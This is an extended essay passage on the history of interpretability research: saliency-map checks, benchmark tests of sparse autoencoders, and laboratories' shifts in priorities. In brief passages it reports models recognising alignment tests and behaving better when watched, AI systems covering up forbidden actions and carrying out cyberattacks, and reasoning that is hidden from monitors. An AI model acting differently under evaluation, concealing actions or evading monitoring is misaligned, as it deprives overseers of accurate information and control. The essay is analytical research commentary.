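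Researchers don't always interpret the check correctly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises its own image classifier from the top down, finds that the maps change a lot, and takes this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model really uses. Binder and colleagues had pointed out three years earlier that a map of pure noise would change just as much, so the test can't support that conclusion. In these examples, the 2018 test is better known than the corrections to it, perhaps because it is easier to remember.

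Other studies tested whether the highlighted pixels matter. Sundararajan and colleagues had seen that damaged images look unlike anything in training. To avoid this problem, Hooker and colleagues in 2019 removed the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new network on what was left, and measured how much accuracy fell. If the method had found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall more than it does when pixels are removed at random. For many popular methods, including plain and integrated gradients, it did not. Only some versions that combine maps from many noisy copies of the image clearly beat random removal.

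Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but the new network is not the one the map was meant to explain, and it may learn to rely on pixels that the original ignored. So a method that does badly on this test has failed to find the pixels that a network needs, which is somewhat different from misdescribing the original network. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, and Rong and colleagues showed in 2022 that the shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class.

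Researchers kept making saliency maps despite these results. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, cite nine papers that had used them on medical images and warn of a serious safety risk if hospitals rely on them uncritically. Arun and colleagues later tested eight methods on chest X-rays, and every one failed at least one of their checks. Yet in 2023 and 2025 engineers were still extending saliency maps to new kinds of network, including object detectors and vision transformers. By then, running a sanity check had become part of publishing a saliency method.

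Gradients also came back among mechanistic researchers, as a quick substitute for activation patching, which takes a separate run of the model for every internal component. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on an altered one, and $M$ the score of the answer. A first-order approximation gives

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

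Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every component at once. The formula is nearly the same as gradient times input, with internal activations in place of pixels and a second prompt in place of the black reference image. It has the same weakness when the output is saturated. Marks and colleagues reduced this problem in their work on SAE circuits by using a form of integrated gradients.

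The revival improves on the earlier, mistaken use because researchers can test the estimates directly, which makes a quick but unreliable estimate much less harmful. They can take the components with the highest estimates, patch them one by one and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Pixels have no equally natural replacement value, so the arguments over black reference images and blurred patches never ended.

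### Ruling out, raising standards and leaving

Leavitt and Morcos argued that these problems took so long to discover because researchers seldom stated a hypothesis that could turn out false. Researchers typically showed a heat map over a cat's ears and let readers conclude that the ears mattered, without saying what the map would have looked like if the ears hadn't. Attractive pictures made this worse because they give people a feeling of understanding whether or not they are accurate. Maps that emphasise edges will also usually match what a person already finds important.

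Researchers also wanted to test saliency maps on people. If the maps explain a network, someone who has seen them should be better at predicting what it will do. In a 2017 study of a system that answers questions about images, the maps did not improve people's predictions, and a 2020 study of an image classifier found only a weak improvement.

Leavitt and Morcos also criticised the study of single neurons, just as the Circuits articles were drawing attention to it. In their example, a neuron responds to random static, but a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. They include the first Circuits article in a long list of works that make claims from visualisation alone. That is unfair to the curve detectors, for which Olah's team had offered several tests that could have failed, but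 it fits many of the neurons that the team described in less detail. Researchers who moved from saliency maps to pictures of neurons had to solve the same problem again, and researchers later had to run randomisation tests on SAEs for the same reason.

A critique like Adebayo's is much more decisive against a particular use of a method than against a whole approach. Guided backpropagation is unsuitable for debugging the X-ray network, because its maps look the same when the network is broken. But plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, so a practitioner who took it seriously could switch to one of them and keep producing heat maps. This also makes herding harder to identify. In the simple cascade model, one good public test should be enough to send a crowd elsewhere, yet most saliency researchers stayed. Shared software and habit may have kept them there, but staying could also have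 been a reasonable response to a test that only some of the methods failed.

To abandon a method entirely, people also needed an alternative that did the same job. Olah's team could use circuits, but a radiologist checking one doubtful prediction about an X-ray had no use for a method that took thousands of hours on a single network.

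## Controlled tests of sparse autoencoders

The first large comparison of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with simpler methods came out in January 2025. Since then, other groups have run SAEs on untrained networks, replaced parts of the SAEs with random numbers, and retrained them from different starting points. Most of the results were disappointing, though several tests measured the SAE's labels or the scoring method at least as much as the SAE itself.

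### Detecting and steering concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with several other methods for detecting whether a text contains a given concept and for steering a model to write about it. They tested two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, using the open SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for them. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list of SAE labels. The supervised methods got 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained it. The test set included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in another sense, such as a text about river banks for a concept related to money.

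The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
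| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a learned direction | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The labelled latent was much worse at detecting concepts than a program that counts words without looking inside the model. But when Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So latents that could detect the concepts usually existed, but the public labels were attached to the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs did poorly partly because these labels lean towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. The good score for word counts also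 suggests that the synthetic texts were easy to tell apart by vocabulary, so small differences among the top methods mean little.

Methods that were better at detecting concepts were not reliably better at steering. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, steered better than the SAE in 59% of comparisons. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE. Apart from ReFT-r1, which Wu's team invented, every method that adds a fixed direction to the activations steered much worse than fine-tuning and prompting.

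Prompting is a strong baseline because Google had trained these models to follow instructions, and it is also what anyone would try first. Golden Gate Claude did not include this comparison. Across hundreds of concepts, prompting easily outperformed steering with sparse autoencoders.

The best published defence of SAE steering came sixteen months later. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried to give the latents better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and on few words elsewhere. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. Then they steered the larger Gemma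 model with each latent and scored the answers as in AxBench.

On several forums, the SAEs now steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They nearly matched prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but still scored lower overall. The results held at a layer Jørgensen and Hansen had left out while developing the method.

The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it looks because the LoRA score comes from the AxBench concepts, while the new SAE scores come from simpler ones. Prompting did better on the simpler concepts than before, and LoRA probably would have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept, so this can't explain much of the difference. The selection of latents probably explains more, since the latents Jørgensen and Hansen's method had picked still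 steered better than random ones when they kept the old public labels.

The two studies therefore measure different things. AxBench tests whether an SAE can supply a latent for a concept chosen in advance, while the reply looks for the concepts that the SAE handles best. An SAE evidently contains some latents whose effects match their labels when a researcher increases their activation, but it may have nothing suitable for the concept a user wants. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

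### Probes in conditions that should suit SAEs

A dense probe puts a weight on every dimension of the activations, often thousands, so it can learn accidental patterns when data is scarce or misleading. A probe that uses only a few latents has fewer accidental patterns it can fit, provided that the latents match real concepts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested for this advantage under four conditions: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

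They collected 113 classification datasets, including one for predicting whether a headline had run on the front page. For each dataset, they used validation data to choose the best of several standard methods, then recorded its test score. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAEs were a useful addition to a practitioner's tools, the test scores should have gone up. SAE probes did best on some datasets, but adding them produced no consistent improvement in any of the four conditions.

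Several early successes for SAE probes shrank or disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. For instance, taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the standard probes used only the last token. Once a baseline could also combine information from the whole text, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

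They also found that newer SAE designs, which reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, were not significantly better for probing. Much of the work after the 2023 papers had aimed to improve reconstruction in this way.

One objection is that the team used the same layer for every task. If a model represents a concept cleanly only at some other layer, a probe limited to 16 latents loses more performance than a dense probe, which can combine many weak signals. This may have put the SAEs at some disadvantage, though the team doubted that it would change the result.

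In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed test on one practical task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round the model's refusals. Some harmless ones contained a dangerous request inside an innocent task, such as counting the request's words. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training prompts.

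A dense linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of about 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected sparse probes to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

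They also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe relied on, and a test on familiar prompts alone would barely have shown the loss.

The cause of the failure is harder to identify. The SAE may lack some of the relevant concepts or have learned them badly. "Harmful intent" may also be too vague to build from a few concepts, in which case even a flawless SAE would fail. The dense probe was also so close to perfect that the SAEs could at best have tied with it. Smith and colleagues thought the result alone would not have justified a change of direction, but it contributed to the team's decision to give SAEs lower priority.

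These negative results are not fully independent. All three groups relied mainly on the same open collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both of the probing studies. A flaw specific to those SAEs would affect most of this evidence. However, Smith and colleagues belonged to the team that had built the SAEs and had good reason to hope they would do well.

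### Random networks and random dictionaries

The randomisation test that Adebayo's group devised for saliency maps can also be applied to SAEs. If an SAE's latents describe what a language model has learned, an SAE trained on a model with random weights should produce worse latents. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

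They scored the latents with a common automatic method. A language model reads text that activates a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. It then gets new examples with some words highlighted and uses the explanation to judge which highlights are correct. If it does this well, the latent counts as interpretable.

On the largest model, latents from the trained and random networks got very similar scores. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared. On the smallest model, the random networks did noticeably worse than the trained one. This fits the founding work from 2023, in which Anthropic's researchers had already made the same comparison on a one-layer model and found a difference in scores between trained and random networks. That result did not carry over to larger models.

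How can an SAE find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing? Part of the answer may be that language is sparse to begin with, because any sentence leaves out nearly all of the things it could mention. Suppose the input vector is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list that is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are directions. A layer with random weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

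A random layer changes the directions, but the same sparse list $z$ still produces the result. An SAE can therefore find a latent for "Tuesday" after the layer as well as before it. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In small experiments by Heap and colleagues, these steps seemed to make the activations look even sparser, but the researchers did not determine which effect matters more in a full-size model.

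The latents from trained and random networks did differ in a way the score didn't reflect. In the trained models, latents from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, they mostly responded to only one or a few words.

This difference helps explain why the paper's claim became narrower. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which seems to criticize SAEs themselves. The later title criticizes the metrics instead, and according to the revised text, SAEs may well capture things in trained models that random ones lack. The narrower claim still weakens Olah's inference from readable latents to superposition. If untrained networks yield latents that score just as well, readability alone can't show that training put features into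 superposition.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. To match the data, they gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 to it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

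When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs captured 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most common. When all the features were equally common, two of the leading designs captured 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and 43% in the other.

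The TopK result shows that sparse dictionaries don't inevitably fail. Judging by reconstruction error, though, training seemed to have gone reasonably well for the other three designs. The data was also built to satisfy the superposition hypothesis, so when an SAE gives poor results on a real model, the hypothesis may still be true and the SAE may have failed to find the features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of one another.

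The same researchers then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2, while restricting what the SAEs could learn. One version kept the decoder's directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder's. A "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random start stayed at least 0.8.

In the main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored almost the same as normal ones, which looks like strong evidence against SAEs. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. The editing test measures, for example, whether changing the latents can make a model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

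But the interpretability and editing scores come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. Activation vectors in the smaller Gemma model have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, so it can learn a lot.

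The fully frozen versions did worse on most tests, so learning clearly contributes something. With one common design, the normal SAE captured 85% of the variance and the soft-frozen one 79%, compared with about 60% for the versions with a frozen encoder or decoder. On fact editing, the fully frozen versions scored around 0.6. The exception is single-latent probing, where an SAE with a random decoder matched the normal one at 0.70 at one sparsity level. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a researcher will probably find one that correlates with almost any topic, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that an SAE has isolated a concept.

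Korznikov and colleagues also softened their conclusion. In their February 2026 version, they wrote that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's mechanisms. In the revision, they describe the findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with measures of SAEs for images. They adapted the automatic explanation score to patches of photographs and checked it in a user study. The usual measures, such as reconstruction error and sparsity, did not correlate with this score or with one another. A team can therefore make its SAE look better by choosing which measure to report.

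Other interpretability methods share these problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper collects similar artefacts from saliency maps, probes, SAEs and circuit searches, all of which can produce plausible explanations of random networks. In its own example, a probe on a completely random language model predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

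The paper proposes also running every method on a suitable random network and reporting how far the real result exceeds the random one. It presents this as a low bar. A method can pass and still produce several incompatible explanations that fit the network equally well, and a comparison with random weights can't show which one is right.

### Different seeds, different features

If a network has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights.

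The latents of two SAEs come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They ran it separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs produced the same pair and the two latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

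Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained with different random seeds. In a small Pythia model, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Overlap decreased with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and increased with longer training. Across nine seeds of the Pythia SAE, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one.

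Agreement between seeds also depends on the type of SAE. Earlier studies had found more than 90% agreement, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK ones. Yet TopK was the only design that recovered known features well in Korznikov's artificial data. Stability between seeds therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, since two SAEs can learn the same wrong ones.

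Many of the latents that appeared in only one SAE still had good explanations, such as abbreviated place names in legal citations, but latents shared by more SAEs were easier to explain on average. The model may have far more features than an SAE has room for, so that each training run picks up a different selection. Or there may be many ways to divide up the same activations, all about equally easy to interpret. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a single SAE does not give a complete list of what a model represents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the SAE as a practically useful way to break up the activations.

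More than half of the features an SAE finds change when the random seed changes, so a list of them can't rule out a dangerous feature. This undercuts one of the larger hopes for SAEs. Some researchers wanted to list every feature in a model and use the list to show, for example, that the model would never lie.

### Exploration

Defenders of SAEs object that most of these comparisons test the wrong thing. In AxBench and both probing studies, the researchers already knew the concept and had labelled examples of it. Supervised methods are built for that situation, whereas SAEs are more naturally used to discover something unexpected or to supply parts for tracing circuits. Even an ideal SAE, with one clean latent for every feature the model uses, might lose to a dense probe at detecting "harmful intent" if the model has no such feature.

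This is a fair objection, and the negative studies contain some evidence for it. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe trained on those data could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this clue and several others before the main experiment. The SAEs therefore helped clean the data, although the dense probe outperformed them in that experiment.

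Kantamneni and colleagues had similar experiences. In a well-known collection of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE latent picked out mislabeled sentences. In a set of human and AI texts, other latents showed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But the team then looked at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe and found the same problems. The SAE had made the work quicker, partly because a public website already displayed its latents. The team also suspected that the ordinary probe would miss a false clue that was only the second or third strongest in the data.

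Smith and colleagues also mentioned other promising uses, including auditing models for hidden problems, suggesting hypotheses about labelled text and removing concepts from image generators. They considered these results encouraging rather than proof, because few of the successes had been clearly compared with a simpler method. One study that made such a comparison used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, but Smith and colleagues thought the task rather contrived.

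The defence from exploration can excuse almost any failure. If failure on supervised tasks doesn't count against SAEs, their supporters need to say what would. For a fair test, researchers could hide a flaw in a model or a dataset, give one team an SAE and another team ordinary probes and a search tool, and see which team finds the flaw first. Kantamneni and colleagues suggested a similar benchmark, with a lot of interpretive work to do in little time.

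Given current evidence, it is no longer reasonable to claim that SAEs are the best way to detect or steer a concept someone can already name, or that good reconstruction and readable labels prove that an SAE has found the features a model uses. More modest claims have held up better. SAEs extract structure that depends on training, some of their latents have the effects expected from their labels, and they are convenient for exploring unfamiliar data. These findings justify keeping the method, but they would hardly have justified making it the main project of several large laboratories.

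The laboratories could have learned much of this sooner. Each synthetic text for AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the training texts for 500 concepts cost under five dollars, and difference in means requires only two averages and a subtraction. The Pythia models with their original random weights were already public. The teams that trained SAEs in 2023 and 2024 could have tested their own, though outsiders had to wait for Google DeepMind's collection, which came out only five months before AxBench.

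## Researchers' own accounts of why they joined and left

Several researchers have explained in public why they took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and why they later stopped or continued using them. Their statements provide information that dates and experiments can't, such as what they hoped for at the start and which results changed their minds. But all of them had something at stake, whether a team's reputation, a rival method or an employer's interests, and most were explaining decisions they had already made.

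### Google DeepMind's two announcements

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built the open SAEs for Gemma 2, announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that they and much of the community had put a lot of energy into SAEs without any list of a model's true features to check them against. They therefore set a practical test, reasoning that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something that simpler methods couldn't.

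Smith and colleagues based their decision partly on the team's poor results in an experiment on harmful prompts, and partly on parallel studies of probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model. It worried them that people looking for clear successes could find so few. They speculated that the community had somewhat over-invested in SAEs, and thought the large investment had made most sense when SAEs still seemed likely to transform the field. They said they might return to SAEs, but wanted future work to focus less on lowering reconstruction error and more on finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks.

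In the discussion below the announcement, one team member added that SAEs had many internal faults, such as missing features. The same person said that good uses should have been easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped. Team members disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment on harmful prompts.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues wrote in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda had already said in an interview on the race to read AI minds that the idea of fully understanding a model hadn't really panned out. The team would now pick a safety problem, find a "proxy task" on current models that would show progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers following their curiosity would get about two weeks before they had to look for such a task.

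Nanda and colleagues also explained that they had joined the work on SAEs hoping to find a way to turn any activation into something readable, which would have made much of interpretability easier. But in the six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, they learned little about whether this was possible. They built SAEs with lower error without knowing what a given error meant for usefulness, and they now call this a significant tactical mistake. They also admit to a bias, common among interpretability researchers, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. This bias might lead a researcher to choose SAEs without good evidence and without copying anyone, which the models of herding don't account for.

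Their main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on the company's usual alignment tests had fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team took a direction associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although a year earlier DeepMind's researchers would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

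Google DeepMind's researchers themselves raised the question of whether their team was under pressure to prove itself useful to Google. They said it wasn't, and that they had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. Outsiders can't check this, but the researchers also named people outside the AI companies who had argued for a similar approach, so the argument for it doesn't depend on Google's interests.

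### Anthropic's reasons

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Lindsey wrote that over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research on model cognition at other levels of detail.

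Lindsey's reasons concern the models more than the methods. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody had to find out why. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If people can learn less from what a model writes, methods that inspect its activations become more important.

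On this account, the team changed its goals because the need became urgent, so the change would reflect neither herding nor a judgment on SAEs. The explanation is plausible, but the findings about the newest models can't have started a shift that took a year. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that it can investigate its own products. The two laboratories did not decide independently. Lindsey had commented on a draft of DeepMind's December 2025 post, which used his team's work as its main example.

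Anthropic also still works on SAEs. In June 2026 it published a new kind of SAE from its fellowship programme and called SAEs a valuable tool.

### Model diffing and the Jacobian lens

Model diffing was one of the first topics DeepMind's team turned to. Researchers compare two related models, often the same model before and after some training, to find out what changed, and can ignore most of what the two have in common.

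In a project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason step by step. At each word of the reasoning model's answers, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed, using the KL divergence

$$\sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where $p(w)$ and $q(w)$ are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the base model give to $w$ as the next word. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" a 40% chance, the base model gives it 2%, and the other words keep the same proportions. The divergence is then about 0.90. With chances of 41% and 40%, it would be about 0.0002.

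The base and reasoning models mostly behaved alike, but they differed sharply at the start of some sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When made to continue from "Wait", the base model backtracked fairly well. So Venhoff and Arcuschin had the base model write the answers, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and triggered the backtracking with a steering vector. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Training had apparently taught the reasoning model more about when to backtrack than how.

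That project needed no dictionary, but some model diffing still used SAEs. The Transformer Circuits Thread lists two Anthropic notes from December 2024 and February 2025, before DeepMind's first announcement, that used dictionaries for model diffing. The later note used crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on several models at once. A latent that is active in only one of the models may represent something that training added or removed.

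Anthropic's most prominent new tool is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in July 2026. It is meant to show which words a model is ready to use at a given point, including words it never writes. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the computation as nudging one layer and watching what reaches the output. Let $h_\ell$ be the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and $h_L$ the one at the final layer. The lens averages the effect of tiny changes over many prompts and positions:

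$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U J_\ell h_\ell$$

The derivative is a table of numbers called a Jacobian. $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, currently 2 and 1, while the model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas. On average, raising the first activation by one unit raises the final score of "Texas" by 0.8, and raising the second by one unit raises it by 0.1. The lens gives "Texas" a score of $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1.7$. If the effects on "banana" are 0.1 and −0.3, "banana" gets −0.1. So the lens would list "Texas" far above "banana", even though the model's answer is "Austin".

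Every direction in the Jacobian lens already has a word attached, whereas an SAE's latents need to be labeled. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) stresses that an active direction doesn't mean the model is about to write that word. This makes the lens well suited to monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down. But the lens is a crude approximation, because it uses a single linear map in place of all the later layers in every context. It also can't give a one-word label to a concept that has no word in the vocabulary.

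Averaging is also a problem because some positions contribute very noisy gradients. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts a layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and learns how much to weight each one. In practice, the weighting mostly removes clusters that give poor results.

By late November other researchers had produced enough variants to warrant a guide, *the logit lens zoo* (2026), which also points to a benchmark and a table for choosing a lens. This could be the start of another wave. If so, researchers have begun comparing methods sooner than they did with SAEs, for which a broad comparison took more than a year to appear.

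Anthropic has also built natural language autoencoders. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The two copies replace the SAE's encoder and decoder, and the description replaces its list of latents. Subhash Kantamneni had led the test of SAE probes on 113 datasets, and his co-author Sam Marks had publicly questioned what such tests show about SAEs.

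### Did opinion move only when insiders spoke?

Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, gave a much harsher account of the SAE years in 2026. He had helped to create AxBench, in which SAEs did badly, and he works on causal interventions, a rival approach, so he had reason to welcome the decline of SAEs. He does, however, defend the wider field's record of practical improvements in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. On 5 August 2024, five months before AxBench came out, he had already written on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because there was no record of successes to justify neglecting the alternatives.

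Potts says people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing from about 23 May 2024, when Golden Gate Claude appeared, to 26 March 2025, when DeepMind made its first announcement. He often met junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach. A strong mathematical argument might have justified committing to SAEs before the experimental results were in, but he thinks the argument was shaky, partly because many different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. He would have preferred a wider range of methods. His starting date fits the junior researchers better than the large laboratories, which had committed to SAEs earlier.

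He also says that most of the negative evaluations had little influence until prominent insiders began to criticise SAEs, and that opinion then changed abruptly. If he is right, researchers were responding more to the critics' reputations than to the results.

The dates only partly support this claim. A study of using SAEs to remove knowledge from a model reported poor results in October 2024, but it covered only one kind of task. AxBench and the first version of the study on random networks appeared in January 2025, and the comparison on 113 datasets followed in February. Researchers therefore had about two months to respond to these broader tests before DeepMind spoke. Many would have needed that long to finish a project, so their silence doesn't show that they were ignoring the results.

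DeepMind's explanation also contradicts the strongest version of the claim. Smith and colleagues named AxBench among their reasons, so Potts's own group had helped persuade the insiders. Insiders and outsiders are also hard to separate, because two of the researchers behind DeepMind's announcement had worked on the February study.

Potts and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher who is much more hopeful about SAEs, both think DeepMind's announcement was the turning point. If they are right, many people changed their minds when a respected team did, although much of the evidence the team cited was already public. This could still have been sensible, because the announcement included new experiments and negative results are more convincing when they come from people who had hoped for success.

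### Too much enthusiasm, then too little

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso says that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should work on something else. He thinks this is an overcorrection. He credits much of the earlier excitement to Nanda's charisma and the large number of young researchers Nanda was mentoring. SAEs had not helped his own research on small recurrent networks, and he had stayed out of the 2024 boom, so his reputation depended little on whether SAEs worked.

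Garriga-Alonso concedes that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variance in a model's activations. But he argues that many latents are readable and that the results on random networks probably show the weakness of automatic labelling. He would like researchers to try many new designs. He also calls SAEs humanity's best attempt so far at finding the concepts a language model uses, and thinks that finding them is the only way to understand such models fully. The claim that this is the only way is much harder to defend, since others pursue full understanding in other ways. Lee Sharkey's group, which he mentions, had left SAEs for theoretical reasons and begun decomposing a model's weights instead.

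Marks, who works at Anthropic and had used SAE latents to trace circuits, objected in March 2025 that even a perfect SAE could have failed DeepMind's probing test. He added that when a simple method that ignores the model's internals beats an SAE, people should lower their opinion of interpretability in general, because the task didn't need interpretability. But he thought it counted against SAEs themselves when they reconstructed activations badly or missed features.

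Marks's example of a good use is a classifier that predicts people's jobs from short biographies and has learned to rely on their gender. A researcher can find the gender-related latents behind the prediction and switch them off, without any data labelled by gender. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

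Marks said he had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering with some connection to a model's mechanisms. He later realised that many others had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's features, and he agreed that they had to change their minds a lot. The two groups wrote similar papers for different reasons, so a newcomer who looked only at the number of people working on SAEs could easily have overestimated how many shared that hope.

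### Pragmatic or ambitious?

Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, replied within days to DeepMind's December 2025 post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He was speaking for himself but also defending his current research, which involves training models with very sparse connections so that their circuits are easier to read.

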